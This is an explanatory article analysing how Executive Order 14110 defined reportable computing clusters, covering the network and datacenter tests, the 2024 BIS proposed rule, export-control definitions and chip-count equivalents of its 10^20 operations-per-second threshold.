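# The computing-cluster reporting definition in Executive Order 14110 and its critics

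## What the 2023 order required and how it defined a cluster

Executive Order 14110 was a directive on artificial intelligence that US President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Most of it gave instructions to federal agencies, but one provision required anyone in the private sector who held a very large computing cluster to report it to the government. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set three tests for such a cluster, which had to meet all three. It had to have "a set of machines physically co-located in a single datacenter". Networking "of over 100 Gbit/s" (100 billion bits per second) had to connect those machines, directly or through other machines. The cluster also needed a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI".

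The stated purpose was "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from companies to judge whether US industry could support the national defense. The Commerce Department gave a more concrete aim in a proposed rule, published in the Federal Register in September 2024. Officials wanted to know how many US companies were developing powerful AI models, planned to, or had "the computing hardware necessary" to do so, so that they could decide whether the government needed to stimulate development. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which ran the reporting, also cited concerns about safety, cyberattacks and misuse by foreign adversaries. Counting companies' capacity is a better rationale for the cluster requirement than safety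 is, because a list of sites shows who could train a powerful model but not whether the model is safe.

### Clusters, accelerators and operations

A computing cluster is a group of computers wired together to work on one job. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of computing power "that can be viewed as a single system", even when its parts are far apart. According to the paper, AI clusters are usually concentrated in large data centers because communication over distance makes the work less efficient. The order's definition was narrower and covered only machines in one data center.

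The machines in an AI cluster contain accelerators, which are chips built to do the arithmetic of AI training quickly. The most used accelerator in 2023 was Nvidia's H100. The kind of AI model the order addressed is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training means running data through the model, measuring how wrong the output is, adjusting the weights slightly, and repeating these steps an enormous number of times.

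One chip cannot train a large model in any useful time. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *The AI Executive Order*, took the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip from its datasheet as 1,979 trillion operations per second, which is generous because it assumes sparsity, a feature that skips certain zeros. Even at that speed, one H100 would need about 1,600 years for a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold for the order's separate rule on models. Fifty thousand would need about twelve days. Developers therefore divide the work among thousands of accelerators, which must repeatedly exchange partial results. On a slow network the chips spend much of their time waiting, so a definition meant to pick out training clusters would include a test of the network as well as of raw speed.

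An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. The order counted operations on integers (whole numbers) and on floating-point numbers, which are a computer's version of scientific notation. Most AI training uses floating-point numbers, though Sastry and colleagues note that this could change. Counting both kinds prevented developers from escaping the rule by switching formats. The order's definitions of integer and floating-point operations are loose. Each covers any "mathematical operation or assignment", so, read literally, even storing a value counts. Neither specifies precision, the number of bits in each number, although a chip's speed depends heavily on it.

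The figure of 10^26 operations is the total computation used to train a model, while 10^20 operations per second is the speed a cluster can theoretically reach, whether or not anyone has trained a model on it. People often confuse the usual abbreviations, FLOPs for the total and FLOPS for the speed. A cluster exactly at the order's threshold would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, if it ran at its theoretical peak. Real training never keeps every arithmetic unit busy, and at a third of the peak speed the same run would take about five weeks.

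### The two reporting duties

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose two duties on private actors. The order itself bound only the Secretary, but Morrison Foerster still found it noteworthy that private actors came under obligation at all, since executive orders typically address government officials.

The first duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, what the order called dual-use foundation models. These are AI models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of weights, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples were help with biological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and evasion of human control through deception. The companies had to report their ongoing and planned training, who owned and possessed the resulting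 weights, and how they protected the training and the weights against theft and tampering. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

The second duty concerned hardware. It applied more widely than the first but required much less information. Companies, individuals and other organizations that acquired, built or held what the order called "a potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report that they had done so, along with the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. They did not have to report who used the cluster, what ran on it or how well they guarded it. The duty depended on the hardware's capacity, so a company could have to report even if it only rented its machines to others and had no plan to build an AI model. When the Commerce Department proposed its rule in the Federal Register, it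 confirmed that a company that both held a cluster and developed powerful models had to report both sets of information.

One reason to ask about hardware separately is timing. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before the order, Jeff Alstott (2023) described three stages in the life of an advanced AI system: a large concentration of chips, training, and release. Alstott, a scientist at the research organization RAND and a former White House official, wanted oversight at each stage because nobody can stop a model's spread after its developer publishes it. Until the order, as Sastry and colleagues point out, the government typically learned of a new advanced model when its developer announced it. A cluster exists before the model trained on it, and is easier to find because it is physical, draws a lot of power, and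 contains chips that can be counted. A list of clusters could also serve as a check on the first duty, since officials would know whom to ask if a capable site produced no model reports. The order does not mention this last use, which is an inference from the structure of section 4.2.

The order imposed a broad reporting duty but left key terms undefined. Section 3 defines 33 terms, including "crime forecasting" and "omics", but not "computing cluster" or "large-scale". The order also doesn't explain the word "potential" in "potential large-scale computing cluster". The scope of the duty therefore depended on the three tests in section 4.2(b)(ii), and one of these was poorly drafted. The thresholds for models use "greater than" and the network test uses "over", but the speed test has neither. Read literally, it would cover only a cluster of exactly 10^20 operations per second. Sastry and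 colleagues treat the number as a minimum, which is the only sensible reading.

### A stopgap

Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to define, and "update as needed on a regular basis", the technical conditions for reportable models and clusters, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The three cluster tests applied only "until such technical conditions are defined", as did the model threshold of more than 10^26 operations in training, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

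Early commentators accepted that the thresholds were temporary. The day after the signing, the newsletter Understanding AI called them crude in *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* and expected Commerce Department standards to replace them. That expectation was sensible, since better algorithms might soon allow developers to match the best existing models with far less computing. The law firm Arnold & Porter described the conditions as interim in *Expansive Reporting Requirements on AI Technologies* (2023). Morrison Foerster thought questions about which models the thresholds covered would probably become moot once the Secretary of Commerce updated the thresholds.

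The update never took effect. The department published a draft replacement ten and a half months after the order was issued but had not finished it when the order was revoked. The order's interim figures, which had no stated end date, therefore remained its cluster test for almost fifteen months.

### The same words for cloud customers

The cluster definition appears again in section 4.2(c)(iii) of the order, among provisions on foreigners who rent computing power from American cloud companies. Section 4.2(c) told the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their services to train a large AI model whose capabilities might be used for "malicious cyber-enabled activity". The report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Providers would also have to obtain the same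 information from foreign resellers of their services, and bar any reseller that refused to provide it.

The order again supplied a provisional definition of which models had such capabilities, for use until the Secretary replaced it. It repeated the same three cluster tests, changing only "computing capacity" to "compute capacity", but joined them to the model threshold with the word "and". A foreign customer's training run therefore counted only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the definition.

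| Provision | Who reports | What triggers the report | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2(a)(i), with 4.2(b)(i) | Companies developing powerful models | More than 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 on mainly biological data | Defense Production Act |
| 4.2(a)(ii), with 4.2(b)(ii) | Anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a large cluster | A cluster that passes the three tests | Defense Production Act |
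| 4.2(c) | US cloud providers, about foreign customers | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster that passes the three tests | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |

For domestic reporting, the two thresholds applied independently. An idle cluster was reportable, and so was a sufficiently large model, wherever its developer trained it. For foreign cloud customers, both thresholds had to be met. A foreign company would not be reported if it rented an enormous cluster for a modest training run, or if it passed 10^26 operations on a cluster too slow to qualify. The cloud provision also left out the lower threshold for biological models. The legal basis differed too, as Arnold & Porter explain. The cloud rules relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents had already used against foreign cyberattacks, while the domestic duties relied on the Defense Production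 Act, whose recent uses had drawn criticism for straying from its original purpose.

### Where the numbers came from

Officials explained the aim of only the threshold for models. At a briefing before the order's release, an administration official said the government had set the number so that it would miss existing models but probably catch the next generation. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, attended the briefing and described the remark to Will Henshall (2023), who reported it in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*. The remark fits an estimate from the time by the research group Epoch, which put the training of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best public model, at about a fifth of 10^26 operations. A White House spokesperson told *MIT Technology Review*, in a statement that Morrison Foerster quote, that the mandate would be enforceable and would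 apply to all future commercial AI models in the US. Taken literally, that is wrong, because most commercial models would never come near the threshold.

No comparable public statement has come to light explaining who chose the cluster thresholds of 10^20 operations per second and 100 Gbit/s, or why. Arnold & Porter observe that measuring by processing speed was in line with recent US export controls on advanced chips and supercomputers. This suggests a shared approach within government but does not explain either number.

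The order's idea of reporting clusters, though not its numerical thresholds for them, can be traced to RAND. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his April 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, RAND president Jason Matheny (2023) proposed that the government use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large AI clusters, training runs and trained models. He gave more than 1,000 AI chips as an example of a large cluster. By September, Alstott was recommending reports on clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, along with security rules for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order has the same 10^26 threshold for models, but its cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second is much higher than either chip figure. By Morrison Foerster's count, it comes to around 50,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, five times Alstott's number and fifty times Matheny's. Neither testimony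 contains a network speed or a single-datacenter condition.

RAND's role in drafting the order became a political dispute. In December 2023 *Politico* reported that the organization had played a key role, as summarized in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). The next year Senator Ted Cruz sent Matheny a hostile letter about it (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz cited *Politico*'s finding that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had worked on section 4 in particular, but he also noted that a RAND spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. He claimed that the order captured all six recommendations in Alstott's testimony, which is an exaggeration where clusters are concerned. Alstott also wanted cluster operators to maintain adequate cybersecurity and to check the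 identity of anyone running a very large computation, whereas the order required the holder of a cluster only to report it. RAND very probably influenced the decision to make clusters reportable, but the published record does not connect it to the wording of the three tests.

### Timeline

- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs the order, and the cluster definition becomes the provisional test for reporting.
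- **26 January 2024:** BIS sends a mandatory survey to companies it has identified as developing or planning powerful models, two days before the 90-day deadline. The White House soon announces that agencies have met every such deadline, as Raul and Mushka recount in *The US Plans to Lead the Way on Global AI Policy*.
- **11 September 2024:** BIS publishes the proposed rule, with quarterly reports and a revised cluster test that Akin Gump, in *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), give as 300 Gbit/s and 10^20 operations per second.
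- **January 2025:** President Donald Trump revokes the order, in keeping with what Leo Schwartz of *The Information* describes as a promise of light-touch AI regulation.
- **Today (December 2026):** The order's definition has no legal force, and the proposed rule never became final; AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as not enacted.

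## When machines count as one cluster

The order's speed threshold applied to a whole cluster, so the owner of a large site had to work out which of its machines belonged together. A company with two halls of accelerators, each with 60% of the reportable speed, would have had to report them only if they formed one cluster. To count as one cluster, the machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s".

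The order, as printed in the Federal Register, defines none of the nouns in these phrases. "Machine" most naturally means a server, a computer with its own processors, memory and network ports. A typical AI server holds eight accelerators. "Physically co-located" means that the hardware is in one place. The word "physically" matters because cloud companies rent out virtual machines, which software can present as a single system wherever the hardware is. "Data center networking" ordinarily means the switches and cables that carry data between machines inside a site, not the long-distance lines between sites. A speed of 100 Gbit/s is 12.5 gigabytes per second, enough to send a five-gigabyte film in less than half a second.

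The order's wording also leaves unclear which machines count toward the threshold of 10^20 operations per second. It covers a cluster "that has a set of machines" meeting the conditions, so the capacity could be that of the set or of the whole cluster. If the whole cluster's capacity counted, a company with machines across the country would meet the location condition with just two of them in the same datacenter, and the single-datacenter requirement would exclude almost nothing. The sensible reading is that the same set of machines must meet all three conditions.

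### How a chain of links makes one cluster

Suppose a 400 Gbit/s cable joins machine A to machine B and another joins B to machine C, but no cable runs between A and C. A and C can still exchange data through B, so they are transitively connected, and all three machines belong to one set. A fourth machine, D, joined only to C by a 25 Gbit/s cable, is outside the set because every path to it includes that link, which is too slow.

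The same procedure works for a site of any size. In a diagram of the site, each machine and switch is a dot, and only links faster than 100 Gbit/s are drawn as lines. Each group of dots joined by lines, directly or through other dots, is a separate candidate cluster, which mathematicians call a connected component.

Without the word "transitively", the test would have covered almost no clusters, because machines in a data center rarely connect directly to each other. They connect to switches, which connect to other switches. Directly connecting every pair of machines at a site with 5,000 of them would take about 12.5 million cables.

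A chain of fast links shows that data can pass between machines, but not how much. Two halls with thousands of machines each would count as one cluster if a single 400 Gbit/s cable joined them, although that cable would be a severe bottleneck for a training run across both. Bisection bandwidth, which engineers define as the total capacity of the links between one half of a network and the other, would have matched the order's purpose more closely. But operators would have had to calculate it and officials would have had to check the calculation, whereas anyone with a wiring diagram can see whether a fast path exists.

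### Why training needs fast links

One common way to train a large model is to give each group of accelerators a copy of the model and its own share of the data. The groups combine their proposed adjustments to the weights before any of them starts the next step. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, one full set of adjustments is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. Sending it through a single link takes 4 seconds at 400 Gbit/s, 16 seconds at 100 Gbit/s and about 27 minutes at 1 Gbit/s, the speed of an ordinary office network. A training run repeats this exchange many thousands of times. Real systems divide the traffic among many links and send much of it while the chips are still calculating, so the actual waits are far shorter, but still long enough on a slow network to delay training significantly.

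Most ordinary computing has no such step. A web server can answer one visitor independently of thousands of other servers, and a slow connection delays only that visitor. The same is largely true of running a finished AI model, since separate copies can serve different users. A fast network is therefore a reasonable sign that an owner built a site for training, but it isn't proof, because weather simulations and large storage systems also need fast links, and cloud companies have been speeding up their general networks for years.

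### Over 100 Gbit/s of what?

The order does not specify where to measure the 100 Gbit/s. It could be the speed of one link, or the combined speed of all the links serving one accelerator or leaving one machine. For AI servers, these speeds can differ by a factor of 32. The table uses Nvidia's and Amazon's published specifications for machines with eight accelerators each, and counts only the network meant for traffic between accelerators in different machines.

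| Server | On the market from | Gbit/s per link | Gbit/s per accelerator | Gbit/s per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DGX A100 | 2020 | 200 | 200 | 1,600 |
| Nvidia DGX H100 | 2023 | 400 | 400 | 3,200 |
| Amazon EC2 P5 (H100 chips) | 2023 | 100 | 400 | 3,200 |
| Nvidia DGX B200 | 2024–25 | 400 | 400 | 3,200 |
| Nvidia DGX B300 | 2025 | 800 | 800 | 6,400 |

Nvidia specifies 1,600 Gbit/s per accelerator for its Rubin generation of 2026. All of these servers far exceed 100 Gbit/s if bandwidth is measured per accelerator or per machine. Amazon's P5 divides its 3,200 Gbit/s among 32 network cards, which is exactly 100 each, and the order required "over" 100. A cluster of P5 servers might therefore have fallen outside the definition if each link was measured separately. But Amazon advertised those clusters at up to 20,000 H100s, well short of the order's speed threshold, so they were probably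 not reportable anyway.

The bandwidth test therefore seems to have excluded no real AI cluster that met the order's computing threshold. Anyone who spends billions of dollars on accelerators also buys a network fast enough to use them fully. The test did determine which machines' computing capacity was added together.

For that job the per-machine measure makes the most sense. The order refers to connections between machines and never mentions accelerators, so the per-accelerator measure has the least support in the wording. The per-link measure would let an owner change the result without changing what the cluster could do. The owner could connect two halls with a thousand cables of exactly 100 Gbit/s each, 100,000 Gbit/s in total, and still describe them as separate clusters.

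The order set its threshold at "over 100" Gbit/s but did not define how to measure a link's speed. On a literal reading, 100-gigabit Ethernet, a standard product, does not exceed 100. However, such a link actually carries about 103 billion bits per second, because the equipment adds extra bits to help the receiver decode the signal. The export-control glossary of the Bureau of Industry and Security has a term for a rate that includes this overhead, "total digital transfer rate", but the order did not use it. The order also did not specify whether to add the two directions of a link, which would turn 100 Gbit/s into 200. The usual convention is to use the advertised speed in one direction, and on that basis 100-gigabit Ethernet did not meet the threshold. The distinction mattered little for AI servers but a good deal for general cloud sites, where links of that speed were common in 2023.

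### A building or a campus?

People in the industry use "data center" to mean either one building or a campus of buildings that share a power supply. The order refers to a "single datacenter" without specifying which meaning applies, and there is no known public BIS guidance on the question.

BIS had reason to know that the term "data center" was unclear. In January 2024 the US-China Business Council (2024) told the agency that the phrase "use in data centers", in a separate rule on chip exports, needed clarification because data centers vary widely in size, power and structure. The council suggested that the government either identify the data centers it was concerned about or tie the phrase to the chips' technical parameters.

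The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already answered a similar question from companies about chip factories. Its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) treats two buildings on one campus as separate "facilities" if they make chips of different generations. BIS relied on an existing definition in the export regulations, which describes a facility as a building or outdoor area that people use for a particular purpose. A company with two computing halls could have cited this answer, but only as a weak analogy, because the order used a different word and came with no definition that mentions buildings.

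*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which counts these systems, defines an AI supercomputer as a system that can support training large models and stands on one "contiguous campus". The definition is based on the type of chip and the system's total performance, not on network speed.

Physics also supports the campus reading. Light travels through 500 meters of optical fiber in about 2.5 microseconds, so a wall and a parking lot between two halls make little difference to a training run if enough fiber connects them. A test based on walls would have reflected the layout of the owner's buildings more than the owner's ability to train a model. Still, a lawyer advising a company in 2024 could have defended either reading.

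### Four cases under the order

Suppose two buildings on one campus are joined by fiber and each has 60% of the reportable speed, as in the example at the start. If the fiber runs at more than 100 Gbit/s, the machines in both buildings count as one set under the network test. Whether the owner must report them then depends on whether "datacenter" means the campus or the building. If it means the campus, the owner has one cluster at 120% of the threshold and must report it. If it means the building, the owner has two clusters and doesn't have to report either, even if a single training run uses both every day.

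**One building with two separate networks.** Again let each network's machines have 60% of the speed that triggers reporting. They share a datacenter on any reading, but no chain of fast links joins them, so they are two clusters and the owner reports nothing. This result is reasonable, since the two halves cannot easily train one model together, but it depends on details of the wiring. AI servers usually have extra ports for storage and management, and on Nvidia's DGX H100 these can run at up to 400 Gbit/s. If both halves use the same fast storage system, a chain exists and the definition, read literally, makes them one cluster, although it was almost certainly not written with storage traffic in mind. An owner could also install a second network, or unplug the joining cables before a reporting date and plug them back in later.

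In a general cloud data center with a fast network, thousands of ordinary servers and several groups of accelerators share one building and one network, and hundreds of customers rent them for unrelated jobs. The ordinary processors add little to the total, since it would take millions of them to reach 10^20 operations per second. The accelerators add up quickly, and the definition counts all of them that fast links connect, whether or not anyone ever uses them together. The words "for training AI" do little to exempt the owner, because they describe what the capacity could do, and accelerators used only to run finished models can usually train new ones too.

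Read literally, the definition could also combine two competitors' machines into one cluster that neither company possesses in full. Many companies rent space in data centers that someone else owns, and fast cables often connect one tenant's equipment to another's. The duty to report fell on whoever acquired, developed or possessed a cluster, so a sensible official would have counted each owner's machines separately, but the definition itself did not require this.

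**One training run spread over distant sites.** The definition is clearest in this case, because sites in different states are not a single datacenter on any reading. Each site is measured against the threshold separately, so five sites at 60% of the threshold trigger no cluster report. Companies were already training this way when the order appeared. Google disclosed in December 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers. Pilz and colleagues expect the practice to spread because of how much electricity the systems need. If the trends they measured continue, the leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors, and they know of no industrial facility on that scale.

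The gap mattered less for American developers, because the model threshold still applied to them. It mattered more for foreign customers of American cloud companies, whose training runs counted only if they used a cluster that met the definition. A very large run that a foreign customer split among several sites, each too small to meet the definition, would have gone unreported.

In *Cloud Wars* (May 2024), Anna Blue and Var Shankar made the related criticism that the order did not account for alternatives to the cloud that malicious users might turn to, "such as networks of connected devices". Such a network would fail both boundary tests because its machines would be scattered and most of their connections slow. For the same reasons, it would have been a poor way to train a very large model in 2023, so this omission weakened the cluster definition less than the treatment of large, well-connected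 sites did.

### What the proposed rule changed

In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation that would change which machines count as one cluster. The draft in the Federal Register still required the machines to be transitively connected, but by networking "of greater than 300 Gbit/s", three times the order's figure. It also dropped the words "physically co-located in a single datacenter". The higher figure excludes slower links and so tends to produce smaller clusters, but dropping the location test allows much larger ones.

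| Case | Under the order | Effect of raising 100 to 300 Gbit/s | Effect of dropping the single-datacenter words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buildings, one campus, joined by fiber | One cluster if "datacenter" means campus, two if it means building | None if the fiber is faster than 300 Gbit/s; otherwise always two clusters | One cluster, whatever "datacenter" means |
| One building, two separate networks | Two clusters, unless some other fast network joins them | A shared storage network of, say, 200 Gbit/s no longer joins them | None inside the building, but either network may now extend beyond it |
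| General cloud data center | All accelerators with a fast path between them count together | Servers with slower connections drop out, with little effect on total speed | The cluster may take in the provider's other sites |
| One run over distant sites | Each site counts alone | None, since each site already counts alone | One cluster, if long-distance lines count as data center networking |

Dropping the location test was by far the larger change. It fixed the campus problem and gave BIS a way to reach training runs across several sites. But transitive connection has no natural stopping point. A large cloud company links its buildings to each other, its campuses to regional hubs, and the hubs to a backbone that crosses the country and the oceans, and many of those lines are faster than 300 Gbit/s. Followed far enough, these links join all of the company's accelerators into one cluster.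 The cluster may even extend beyond the company, because large networks exchange traffic with each other over equally fast connections. The order also required owners to report each cluster's location, which would be hard for a cluster that spans three continents.

Only the words "data center networking" could prevent this result. If they mean networking inside a data center, they restore much of the location test that BIS had just removed, along with the old question about buildings and campuses. If they mean any networking that data centers use, they exclude almost nothing. The draft regulation's text used "data center networking", but the explanatory section before it, where BIS invited comments on the same test, used only "networking", which plainly covers a long-distance line.

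The rise to 300 Gbit/s had narrower effects, which again depended on where one measures. Every server in the table above exceeds both thresholds when measured per machine. When measured per link, the DGX A100 exceeds 100 but not 300, while the DGX H100 exceeds both. The new threshold falls between the 200 Gbit/s links of one generation of AI servers and the 400 Gbit/s links of the next, which is probably why it was chosen. That explanation works only if BIS was thinking of individual links or accelerators, and neither the draft nor the order specified this. "Greater than 300" avoided the problem with "over 100" because no common type of link runs at exactly 300 Gbit/s.

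### The missing reasons

BIS did not explain why 300 was the right number or why location no longer mattered. The draft says only in general terms that the department expected to update its technical conditions as technology advanced. The changes were also easy to miss, because BIS wrote in the explanatory section that it had included the order's technical conditions and was also seeking comments on updated ones, but the regulation's text contained only the updated test for clusters.

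The law firm Mayer Brown told clients in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) that the draft had "a higher threshold" than the order. It quoted the two network speeds but did not mention that the draft dropped the order's words about location. This is misleading as a description of the whole change, since a company with several linked sites could have become reportable for the first time. Another firm, Akin Gump, paraphrased the test as 300 Gbit/s "or faster", which would include a link of exactly 300 Gbit/s, but the draft excluded such a link.

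CCIA (2024), which represents computer, internet and telecommunications companies, asked BIS for consistent guidance on measuring computing power. SIIA, the software industry's association, did the same in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). Both recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but those principles concern the total computation used to train a model. Neither association asked how to measure a network's speed or where a cluster ends. Their members may have found the answers obvious or expected to report in any case, so the associations' silence is poor evidence that the wording was clear.

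One commenter asked to restore the old boundary, apparently without meaning to criticize the new one. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, proposed a national registry of large groups of advanced chips. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) recommended defining such a group in the order's original words, including the single-datacenter condition and the 100 Gbit/s threshold, and questioned only the level of that threshold. This definition doesn't fit well with the registry's purpose, which was to give BIS a picture of computing capacity distributed across the country. A separate recommendation, that data centers report the number and type of their chips, would have served that purpose better, because officials could then have added up the capacity across sites.

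### The export-control alternative

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had a different way to draw a boundary, which included a limit on physical volume. In October 2022, a year before the order, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted exports of certain items for use in Chinese supercomputers, citing China's use of advanced computing in weapons design and military decision-making. The definition of a supercomputer that BIS still publishes in the export regulations covers a computing system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop here is 10^15 floating-point operations per second.

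An explanatory note derives the volume by assuming 6,400 square feet of floor and racks, the cabinets that hold servers, measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet. That floor has room for 400 racks side by side. The note adds that the space may include empty floor between racks and adjacent floors of the same building, so leaving wide aisles or moving half the machine upstairs does little to help an owner avoid reporting. The definition doesn't depend on what counts as a datacenter, and it sets no network speed. It requires a "system", which the regulations define as a combination of equipment that operates together to perform a function, and a further note describes typical supercomputers as having thousands of closely coupled processor cores.

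This definition would handle some of the four cases more clearly than the order did. Two buildings on a campus would count together only if both fit within the volume, and distant sites would never count together. Two networks in one room would be separate systems if they worked on separate jobs, even if they shared storage. The general cloud data center would still be difficult to classify, because its machines operate together in some ways and not in others.

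However, the order could not simply have copied the volume. Nvidia's reference design for large H100 installations puts four servers, or 32 accelerators, in a rack, so 400 racks would hold 12,800 accelerators. The order's speed threshold required about 100,000 at 16-bit precision, or about half as many if the chip's higher advertised speed with sparsity counts. A cluster big enough to report would therefore not have fit in the volume. BIS would have needed a larger volume, and would have had to revise it as manufacturers packed more computing into each rack, as Nvidia did with its 2025 racks, which held 72 accelerators.

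The order left precision open. It could have borrowed the export definition's approach unchanged, specifying the number of bits and setting a separate threshold for each bit length.

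## What 10^20 operations per second means in chips

After working out which machines formed a cluster, an owner had to add up their speeds. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, counted both integer and floating-point operations and set the threshold at 10^20 of them per second, as a "theoretical maximum" capacity "for training AI". Manufacturers publish a separate speed for each precision (the number of bits in each number) a chip supports, but the order didn't specify which precision to use. The threshold is equivalent to about 101,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators at 16 bits, about 50,500 at 8 bits, or 25,300 at 8 bits with sparsity.

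A company with 60,000 H100s on one network would therefore have been at 59%, 119% or 237% of the threshold, depending on the choice. Holders of a cluster also had to report its total computing power, so two companies with identical hardware could have chosen differently and sent the government figures that differed by a factor of four.

### Where an advertised speed comes from

Most of the arithmetic in AI training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Engineers call this step a multiply-accumulate and write it as D = A × B + C. An accelerator contains blocks of circuits that each do thousands of these steps at once. In the H100's generation, according to slides by the Nvidia engineers Tirumala and Wong (2024), one block completes 2,048 multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle. The H100 has 132 such blocks and runs at up to about 1.83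 billion clock cycles per second. Multiplying the three figures gives about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second.

Nvidia advertises twice that number, about 990 trillion operations per second, because it counts the multiplication and the addition separately, as datasheets usually do. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, points out that the same hardware can be rated at one or two trillion operations per second depending on how the engineer counts. If a multiply-accumulate counted as one operation, reaching the order's threshold at 16 bits would take about 202,000 H100s. The order's loose definition of an operation could even support counting the multiplication, the addition and storing the result as three operations, though nobody in the industry counts that way.

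Nvidia lets customers slow the H100 by setting its power limit below the maximum of 700 watts. Doing this before a reporting date probably would not have let an owner avoid the reporting requirement, because the order used a theoretical maximum and not a measured speed. The owner would have had trouble arguing that the lower power limit reduced the theoretical maximum.

Versions of the same chip can differ in speed. The figure of 990 trillion operations per second is for the version of the H100 that companies install in large training clusters. Nvidia also sells the H100 NVL, a card for ordinary servers that is about 15% slower. A cluster would have needed about 120,000 of those cards to reach the threshold at 16 bits.

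### Fewer bits, more operations

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the circuits that multiply them are smaller, and halving their length lets a chip fetch twice as many from memory in the same time. On the H100, going from 16 to 8 bits doubles the advertised speed. Tirumala and Wong's slides show the same doubling for Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, and a further doubling from 8 bits to 4.

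In 2023 developers trained most large models mainly at 16 bits, but Nvidia had built the H100 for 8-bit training as well and advertised it for that use. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely at 8 bits in 2024. Such runs do most multiplications at 8 bits but keep the running totals and some other values at higher precision, so no single bit width describes a whole training run.

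Sparsity can double the advertised speed again. If at least two of every four neighboring weights in a model are zero, the chip can skip the multiplications by zero and finish in half the time. Manufacturers then quote a speed that counts the skipped operations. A developer can sometimes trim a finished model to fit this pattern, but few do it while training a large model, because the weights keep changing and a weight that is zero at one step may matter later.

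### The threshold in four accelerators

The table converts the threshold for the H100 and three later chips. Each cell gives the number of chips that together reach 10^20 operations per second, rounded to the nearest hundred, with the speed of one chip in brackets, in trillions of operations per second. The speeds come from the manufacturers, halved where the manufacturer gives only the figure with sparsity. AMD released the MI325X accelerator in 2024. The Blackwell figures are for the chip in the GB200 system, which Nvidia sells in racks of 72 chips. Rubin is the newest accelerator on sale and brought in $20 billion in its first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

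| Accelerator | 16-bit | 8-bit | 8-bit with sparsity | 4-bit | 4-bit with sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 101,100 (990) | 50,500 (1,979) | 25,300 (3,958) | none | none |
| AMD MI325X | 76,500 (1,307) | 38,200 (2,615) | 19,100 (5,230) | none | none |
| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200) | 40,000 (2,500) | 20,000 (5,000) | 10,000 (10,000) | 10,000 (10,000) | 5,000 (20,000) |
| Nvidia Rubin | 25,000 (4,000) | 5,700 (17,500) | not listed | 2,900 (35,000) | 2,000 (50,000) |

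The uncertainty grows with each generation of Nvidia chips. The highest chip count is 4 times the lowest for the H100, 8 times for Blackwell and 12.5 times for Rubin. Rubin is also more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, rather than the usual twice as fast. Nvidia has evidently given most of the chip's new capacity to low-precision work.

Depending on which of these figures is used, a site at the threshold could be very large or fairly modest. It would need 556 Blackwell racks at one end of the range and 70 at the other. Nvidia publishes a reference design for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips. By Nvidia's figures, that site reaches 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits and 14 × 10^20 at 4 bits, so a site exactly at the order's threshold would need about 63 megawatts at 16 bits and about 7 at 4 bits. Nvidia is also supplying 27,500 Rubin chips for a national AI site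 in Japan. The order never applied there, but the site would exceed its threshold by 10% at 16 bits and reach almost ten times the threshold at 4 bits.

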